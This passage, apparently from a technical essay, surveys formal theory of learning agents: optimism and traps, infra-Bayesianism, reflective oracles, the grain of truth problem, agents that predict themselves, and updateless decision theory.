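Assume the environments are deterministic and one of them is true. If the agent receives as much reward as it predicted, it has lost nothing, since none of the remaining environments allowed more. If it receives less, its observations rule out the environment on which it based the prediction. Each environment can be ruled out only once, so the number of errors grows at most in proportion to the number of environments.

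This bound is poor for large classes, but Sunehag and Hutter improve it for environments built from separate laws. If ten features of the world each have two possible laws, there are 1,024 environments but only 20 laws, and the number of errors grows in proportion to the number of laws. In environments that involve chance, few observations strictly contradict a hypothesis, so the agent has to drop hypotheses that become implausible. For countable classes, the agent adds hypotheses gradually.

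The usual axioms of rational choice imply that an agent should maximise expected utility, so Sunehag and Hutter relax them to permit optimism. Suppose one option pays between 0.7 and 0.8 and another pays between 0.2 and 0.85. With credence spread evenly over each range, the expected rewards are 0.75 and 0.525. The optimistic agent still tries the second option, because it might pay 0.85. But the agent does not try a third option that pays between 0 and 0.3, however uncertain that payment is.

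For this reason, Sunehag and Hutter criticise agents that explore only to reduce uncertainty. One such agent, BayesExp, follows the Bayes-optimal policy until it expects to learn more than a set amount by exploring, then seeks information for a whole effective horizon. It is weakly asymptotically optimal, meaning its average shortfall over time tends to zero with probability 1. But it may spend a long time on options it already knows can't be the best.

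The optimistic agent's guarantee also starts from its present history, so it is most useful when the agent can recover from mistakes. Sunehag and Hutter point out that an agent could satisfy this guarantee by destroying itself. They suggest first ruling out every action that would lead to disaster in some possible environment, then choosing optimistically among the rest. In the example, this rules out the risky action, and the agent loses 0.4 per step if A is true. In Hutter's example with one good and one bad action, it rules out both actions.

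### Good on average or good in most environments

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who studies learning agents, argued in an online exchange that intelligence should have a frequentist property, meaning that it is effective in all or most environments. She thought a purely Bayesian property, such as being good on average over a very broad range of environments, explains too little about why intelligent agents outcompete those that rely on instinct and how evolution could produce general intelligence in a fairly restricted environment.

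The other participant saw no difficulty for the Bayesian view. Many priors arise through evolution and those that work survive, so evolution may produce an animal that runs something like AIXI with a simple prior suited to this world. Such an animal needn't do well in most other environments.

Kosoy replied that an agent's success in this world must not be a coincidence. People who fear a hostile AI would kill them worry about this universe, not an average over possible ones. She added that Bayesian agents with simple priors often do very badly in particular worlds. If an agent thinks lifting its left arm may well send it to hell, it will never lift the arm and learn otherwise. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors produce the same behaviour.

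The other participant then granted that the existence of a simple, good prior still had to be explained, since evolution can select a good prior only if there is a simple one, and Bayesian theory doesn't prove that there is. If physics is simple, an agent with unlimited computing power could be born knowing it, but no similar argument covers agents with limited computing power.

Kosoy also suspected that some optimism is part of rationality. Early experimenters with electricity and chemical reactions arguably didn't know enough physics to rule out destroying the world, but they had few other ways to make progress. Serious worries of this kind came later, when physicists knew enough to name specific dangers. But this history is weak evidence, because nobody would be left to report an experiment that had destroyed the world.

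One objection to this whole approach is that people avoid many traps by thinking; for example, they didn't need to try nuclear war to find out that it was a bad idea. Kosoy answered that she used "learning" to mean only that the environment is unknown at first, and that people had gained the relevant knowledge from earlier, safer experience. She accepted that traps make it impossible for any agent to learn every environment, so she wanted to find out in which environments an agent can learn enough about a trap before reaching it.

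A small change to the safe and risky example gives an environment of this kind. Suppose that each time the agent plays safe, it also sees a coin toss that lands heads with probability 0.7 in A and 0.3 in B. It watches 25 tosses and takes the risk only if most of them land heads. It then chooses wrongly less than 2 per cent of the time, so its long-run expected regret falls from 0.24 per step to about 0.01 in the worse case. The agent can bring this regret as close to zero as it likes by watching more tosses when it has more steps ahead.

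The disagreement is therefore partly about where to put assumptions about the world. A Bayesian puts them in the weights of the prior, while someone who wants a per-environment guarantee has to put them in the choice of environment class, but doesn't have to say how probable each environment in the class is.

### Infra-Bayesianism

The per-environment results above assume that the agent's class contains the true environment, or at least a correct description of what the agent will experience. This assumption is doubtful when the environment is more complex than the agent. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, replaces each hypothesis with a set of probability distributions. A hypothesis can then describe some features of the environment and leave the others open. The agent judges a policy by its lowest expected reward over the distributions in the set.

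For example, a hypothesis might specify only that in each round one slot machine pays 1 with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and another with a probability between 0.3 and 0.9. The first machine has the higher worst-case value, 0.6. If the hypothesis is true, the agent should earn at least about 0.6 per round in the long run. The probabilities may change from round to round within these ranges, even in a way that no program could calculate.

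This combines parts of both approaches. The sets are a form of imprecise credence, and axioms about preferences can justify the worst-case rule. But the guarantee holds for every hypothesis in the class and every environment consistent with it, with no averaging over a prior. The guarantee is weaker than an ordinary regret bound, because an agent that earns 0.6 per round counts as having no regret even if the second machine paid 0.9 throughout.

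Traps remain a problem. If A and B are separate hypotheses, the agent can't keep its regret below 0.24 per step in both. If a single hypothesis allows both, the agent plays safe and has no regret by the new measure, but it gives up 0.4 per step if A is true.

Recent papers give regret bounds for simple cases. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gives upper and lower bounds for slot-machine problems of this kind. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes problems with changing states, where a hypothesis may include a recommended action for each state and no predictions about the other actions.

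Kosoy and Pathak (2026) ask in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* when such learning is also fast. In their setting, an adversary secretly picks a hypothesis. In each round, the learner chooses an option, the adversary chooses any distribution the hypothesis allows for that option, and the learner sees an outcome drawn from that distribution. Each hypothesis limits the average outcomes by linear equations, and the reward is also linear.

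Their simplest algorithm is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about what the adversary will do. It keeps a set of average outcomes it considers possible and chooses the option whose worst outcome in this set is best. Since the set starts out small, these worst cases look better than they are. The algorithm repeats its chosen option for a block of rounds and enlarges the set if the average result falls outside it. It never has to learn about outcomes the adversary doesn't use.

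This method's regret grows roughly as T^(2/3), and a better version achieves √T in polynomial time. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is about 464 and 100 respectively after 10,000 rounds. No learner can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak also show that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so a fast method for any of them would also give fast methods for many famous problems that have no known fast method.

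## Agents that belong to the process they predict

The guarantees for learning agents assume that the true environment lies in the agent's hypothesis class, or at least fits one of its hypotheses. This assumption is harder to satisfy when the environment contains other equally capable agents, and harder still when the agent must also predict the actions its own program produces.

Neither reading of probability deals easily with an agent's predictions of its own actions. On the sampling reading, the probability of an action should describe how the action comes about. A deterministic agent such as AIXI takes each action with a chance of 0 or 1, because it calculates which action is best. The action is not drawn from the agent's mixture, and the calculation is too hard for any hypothesis in the mixture to reproduce. The belief reading has trouble because the agent can make its own prediction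 come true. If someone offers it a ticket for 0.30 that pays 1.00 when it goes left, it can buy the ticket and go left. The price it accepts then shows what it is willing to do rather than how strongly it expected to go left.

AIXI avoids the question by treating actions as inputs. Its mixture assigns probabilities to percepts given actions, but not to the actions themselves. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare this to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating the player. A real AI system's computations, however, obey the same physics as everything around it.

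### Predicting actions and percepts together

The most direct remedy is to use the universal prior to predict the whole history, including the actions. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. To evaluate an action, the agent uses its credences in the percepts that could follow, conditional on the history and that action.

When an agent belongs to the process it predicts, its own actions are evidence about the world. Suppose that under one hypothesis the agent goes left with probability 0.9 and every reward is 1, while under another it goes left with probability 0.1 and every reward is 0. The direction has no effect on the rewards, so an agent that treats actions as inputs and gives both hypotheses equal weight expects a reward of 0.5 either way. Joint AIXI instead conditions on its action. Going left raises the weight of the first hypothesis to 0.9, so it expects 0.9 from going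 left and 0.1 from going right. This is a form of evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by the outcomes expected conditional on taking them, whereas causal decision theory considers only what an action brings about.

Joint AIXI is harder to compute than its hypotheses, so the process that generates its history lies outside the hypothesis class. Wyeth and Hutter found it hard to prove anything useful about the actions, so they let an adversary choose the actions and asked whether the agent still learns to predict the percepts.

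In Wyeth and Hutter's main example, actions and percepts are single bits, and the environment returns the last action as the percept. They adapt a theorem that Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane published in 2011 to show that some action sequences prevent joint AIXI from learning this. Its credence in the correct percept keeps falling below some fixed number less than 1, so the product of these credences tends to zero. For example, a hundred credences of 0.9 bring the product below 0.00003. AIXI's usual mixture can't fail in this way because it gives the copying environment a fixed positive weight, and the product never falls below that weight. The harmful sequences must be uncomputable, because the universal prior learns every computable sequence.

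Normalising the prior, so that its probabilities for the next bit sum to 1, solves the problem for deterministic environments. The credence in the correct percept then tends to 1 in any deterministic, lower semicomputable environment that keeps returning percepts, whatever actions the agent takes. The failure in the copying example must therefore come from the missing probability. For example, the prior might give the correct bit 0.6 and the wrong bit 0.001, leaving 0.399 unassigned. Normalising raises the 0.6 to about 0.998. Without normalisation, an agent that interprets missing probability as the probability of death would keep giving substantial credence to dying, even though the percepts continue. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether the result extends to environments that involve chance, but think it unlikely.

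They also describe a mixture that avoids the failure without normalising. It keeps each hypothesis's probabilities for percepts, given the history and the latest action, and updates the weights only by how well each hypothesis predicted the percepts. In the left-or-right example, the weights would stay at 0.5 when the agent acts. Up to a constant factor, this mixture gives any series of percepts at least as much probability as AIXI's usual mixture.

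Nobody knows how well joint AIXI would perform if it chose its own actions. In the copying environment the percept is also the reward, so the best policy is to output 1 forever. If joint AIXI followed this policy, its history would be computable and it would learn the pattern, but no theorem shows that it would follow it. The positive result has a similar gap, since it guarantees that the agent predicts well what follows its actions but doesn't show that those actions are good.

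### Reflective oracles

Another approach gives the agent and its hypotheses access to the same oracle, which in computability theory is an imaginary device that answers questions a program can't settle by itself. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano described reflective oracles in 2015. A program can query a reflective oracle to find out whether a given randomised program, on a given input, outputs 1 with a probability greater than some fraction p. The given program may also query the oracle, and may even be the one making the query.

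The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p, and no if it is less. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

This exception prevents a contradiction. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with a probability greater than 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answers yes, the program never outputs 1, so the answer is wrong. Always answering no is also wrong, because the program then always outputs 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, where the oracle may answer randomly. No other rate works. At 40 per cent, for example, the program would output 1 with probability 0.6, and the oracle would have to answer yes every time. Putnam's diagonal program could calculate a prediction and do the opposite, but this program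 can only do the opposite of a random answer, so its output is random too.

The oracle also handles programs that may never stop. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.25 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle assigns 1 a probability from 0.5 to 0.75 and assigns 0 the remainder. This makes every hypothesis a proper probability measure, whose values a program can find by querying the oracle about one threshold after another.

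With the oracle, a program can also work out Bayes-optimal actions. To compare two actions with expected rewards V₁ and V₂ between 0 and 1, the agent asks the oracle about a program that outputs 1 with probability (1 + V₁ − V₂)/2, which is greater than 0.5 exactly when the first action is better. If the two actions are exactly tied, which no approximation could confirm, the oracle still gives an answer, and either answer is acceptable.

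AIXI can't include another AIXI among its hypotheses, because AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers. An agent with a reflective oracle is at the same level of computability as its hypotheses. Its hypothesis class can therefore include environments that contain similar agents, which makes the learning problem realizable, meaning that the true environment is in the class.

The first proof that reflective oracles exist gave no way to construct one. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, show that one of them is limit-computable. Their algorithm lists all possible questions and builds the oracle in stages. At stage k it chooses approximate answers to the first k questions and checks them by running the relevant programs for k steps. If it can't extend its answers consistently, it goes back and changes an earlier choice.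 It revises each choice only finitely often, though nobody can tell which revision is the last. Leike et al. also prove that a reflective oracle can't be used to solve the halting problem, because its random answers remove too much information.

### The grain of truth problem

Realizability is especially difficult in games, because each player's best strategy depends on what the others believe. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that players of an infinitely repeated game can learn to play approximately a Nash equilibrium, in which no player would gain by changing only their own strategy. Each player must choose a best response to their beliefs, and those beliefs must contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they assign positive probability to the others' actual strategies. Merging of opinions then brings the players' predictions close to the truth. The grain of truth problem is to find a large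 class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

It is easy to find small classes of strategies that contain the best responses to beliefs about their own members. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose two cooperators get 0.75 each, two defectors get 0.25 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 1 while the cooperator gets 0. Consider the strategies that cooperate until a fixed step, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. A Bayesian player who expects an opponent of this kind does best with a strategy from the same class. If the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best strategy can lie outside the class.

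*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) shows that the strategies computable with a reflective oracle form a suitable class. The class contains every computable strategy, as well as best responses to beliefs over the whole class. In a known repeated game, Bayesian players with such beliefs eventually play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium. The 2016 paper had already claimed a solution, but Wyeth and colleagues say it did not fully formulate or prove one for Kalai and Lehrer's problem.

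If the players don't know the game, Bayes-optimal play may fail for lack of exploration, as it can for AIXI. With Thompson sampling, the probability that a player's strategy is within ε of a best response still tends to 1, for any margin ε. The players need not know at the start that other players exist, and their strategies are limit-computable.

These results seem to conflict with earlier impossibility theorems. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, so each player has to be unpredictable. But a Bayesian player has no reason to randomise unless both sides have exactly the same expected value. Foster and Young showed in 2001 that adding a small random real number to the payoffs makes the probability of such ties zero, and that the players then don't learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their class is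 countable and doesn't allow arbitrary real payoffs. The oracle can also produce exact ties through the probabilities it assigns to programs that never stop.

The harder assumption to defend is that all players use the same oracle. There are many reflective oracles, and a strategy that uses one may lie outside the class defined by another. Two players with different oracles could therefore hold coherent beliefs and still give each other's behaviour zero probability. Wyeth and colleagues admit that a shared oracle is hard to justify in general, though they suggest that it might suit members of a common culture. The assumption is less demanding for a single agent that uses one oracle to model itself and its surroundings, because the results apply even if the surroundings don't consult an oracle.

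### Agents that predict themselves

Self-AIXI, which Catt and co-authors proposed in 2023, is uncertain about its own policy. Besides a mixture of environments, it has a mixture of policies, from which it predicts its own later actions. For each available action, it calculates the expected reward if it then acts as predicted, and it takes the action for which this is highest. This replaces AIXI's search through all future choices. Catt and co-authors assumed that the resulting policy is in the class of policies the agent considers, but they didn't give a class for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues show that the policies computable with a reflective oracle are such a class.

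Self-AIXI's beliefs about itself are independent of its beliefs about the environment. Meulemans and colleagues drop this independence assumption. Each hypothesis in their theory describes a "universe" that includes both the agent and its environment. The agent's choice can then be evidence about what similar agents will do.

The difference shows in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where two copies of one agent play each other. With the payoffs given above, an agent that thinks its twin will cooperate with probability q, regardless of its own choice, expects 0.75q from cooperating and 0.25 + 0.75q from defecting, so defecting is always better by 0.25. If the agent instead thinks its twin will make the same choice with probability s, it expects 0.75s from cooperating and 1 − 0.75s from defecting, so cooperating is better whenever s is greater than 2/3.

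On the sampling reading, how often copies of an agent make the same choice depends on the process that produced them, and one could measure it by running many pairs. A causal decision theorist can accept the measured rate and still recommend defecting in a prisoner's dilemma between two copies, because neither copy's choice affects the other's. Someone who recommends cooperating would therefore disagree with the causal decision theorist even if both knew the chances, because they differ about which probabilities should guide a choice.

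Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses is enough to produce such reasoning. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because much of the same program can describe both. They prove that under a universal prior over universes, the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

They also use reflective oracles to place the true universe in the hypothesis class. Their agents then converge to approximate "subjective embedded equilibria", in which each agent's policy is optimal given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. These beliefs can still be wrong about actions the agent doesn't take. For example, if an agent always cooperates, nothing it observes can correct a mistaken belief about what its twin would do if the agent defected.

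### Robots that divide

An agent may also have more than one future. Kosoy imagines a population of robots that remember everything they have observed. The population starts with one robot, which has observed 0. A robot that has just observed 0 observes 1 next. A robot that has just observed 1 splits into two copies, one of which observes 0 next while the other observes 1.

| Step | Histories, one per robot | Share that begin 010 | Share that begin 011 |
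|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 1 | 01 | – | – |
| 2 | 010, 011 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0101, 0110, 0111 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

A hypothesis whose probabilities match these shares at every step must give 010 a probability of 1/2 at step 2. At step 3, it must give 0101 a probability of 1/3 and 0100 a probability of 0. These two should add up to the probability of 010, but they add up to 1/3 instead of 1/2, so no probability measure fits both steps. The steps conflict because copying robots after an event changed the share of them that remember it.

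Nothing in this process is random, so the shares are chances only if someone picks a robot at random. Even then, they depend on when the robot is picked. On the belief reading, a robot about to divide can know the whole process and still have no obvious credence to assign to observing 0 next.

Kosoy first thought that this example defeated every single Bayesian hypothesis, but later qualified the claim. The share that begins 011 continues to 3/5 and 5/8 and tends to about 0.618. One hypothesis does match the shares in the limit, namely that a robot that has just observed 1 will observe 1 again with probability 0.618.

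Her revised example adds choices. Action c puts a robot in state 0 or state 1 with equal probability. Action a then doubles every robot in state 0, while action b doubles every robot in state 1. If all robots alternate between c and a, two thirds of the robots after each a remember that c led to state 0. If they alternate between c and b, only one third do. So the apparent probability of each result of c depends on an action the robots take later. This cannot happen in an ordinary environment, where percepts depend only on past actions.

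Kosoy instead proposes an infra-Bayesian hypothesis in which an adversary chooses the step at which someone samples a robot. She expects that the average robot can learn this hypothesis under any fixed weighting of the robots, so the theory would not need a rule for counting copies. She had not worked out all the proofs.

### Acting on an early prior

An agent that others can predict may do better if it doesn't conditionalise on everything it sees. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950. An agent that sees tails and conditionalises on it expects that paying would only lose it $100, so it refuses. Under updateless decision theory (UDT),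 which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent follows the policy that is best according to its prior, so it pays.

An updateless agent's later choices always agree with its earlier plans. In the post *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, Wyeth argues that this consistency isn't enough to make an agent rational. Priors that capture nothing about reality are just mistaken beliefs. An agent that updates can usually hope that evidence will correct them, but an updateless agent keeps acting on them. Supporters of updateless decision theory disagree about how early the prior should be. In the strongest version, it dates from before the agent existed. Dai's version also keeps the agent's early beliefs about mathematics, so the agent could follow a bad strategy forever because it was once wrong about a calculation.

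Demski illustrates the danger with a prior that gives equal credence to Earth and to a world of lizards, who reward agents for refusing the predictor's request on Earth. If the reward is $50,000, refusing adds 0.5 × 50,000 = $25,000 to the value of a policy, while paying on Earth adds 0.5 × 4,950 = $2,475. The agent therefore refuses on Earth all its life, however much evidence it has that it doesn't live among lizards.

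UDT allows some learning, because a policy can prescribe different actions after different observations. One defender imagines two envelopes, one with $100 and one that leads to a loss of $10,000, and a long calculation that reveals which is which. Even when judged by the prior, the best policy is to do the calculation and open the envelope with $100. The difficulty arises with hypotheses in which the rewards in one world depend on what the agent does in another.

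Defenders also blame the prior, since a belief in rewards after death can mislead an ordinary Bayesian for life too. Demski accepts the comparison but thinks UDT is worse off because it also has the lizard problem. Another reply is that worlds that reward an action may cancel out worlds that punish it. Demski doubts that everything would cancel, though some cancellation would make the problem less common.

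The main defence of updatelessness appeals to consistency. By the agent's own prior, every sacrifice it makes in one world has a good reason in another, and an agent that updates has an incentive to turn itself into one that doesn't. Demski replies that this is a good reason only if the prior is good. Demski also knows of no theorem showing that an updateless agent would keep its own design, and expects that an updateless agent with a broad prior would change its design out of ignorance.

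Wyeth would let an agent choose its commitments using everything it currently knows, starting once it knows at least the basic facts about its world. Wyeth concedes that this has many of the same problems if the agent can rewrite itself as soon as it exists. Demski suggests acting on a prior that lags behind the evidence but eventually incorporates every observation. If the predictor came back every week to ask for another $100 because of the same toss, this agent would pay for a while and then stop. A critic objected that no general rule can separate safe updates from harmful ones, because any update that helps an agent learn could also make it miss a reward for not updating.

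The $4,950 also depends on the coin being fair, which consistency can't establish. For a strict subjectivist, the 0.5 is only somebody's credence. But an agent that will never revise its prior has to get that number right at the start, so Demski wants a standard for priors that goes beyond coherence. For the coin, this means the toss should fit naturally into a series in which the proportion of heads seems to approach one half. The series should also have no other pattern that a reasoner with limited powers could exploit. Demski admits this is close to frequentism.
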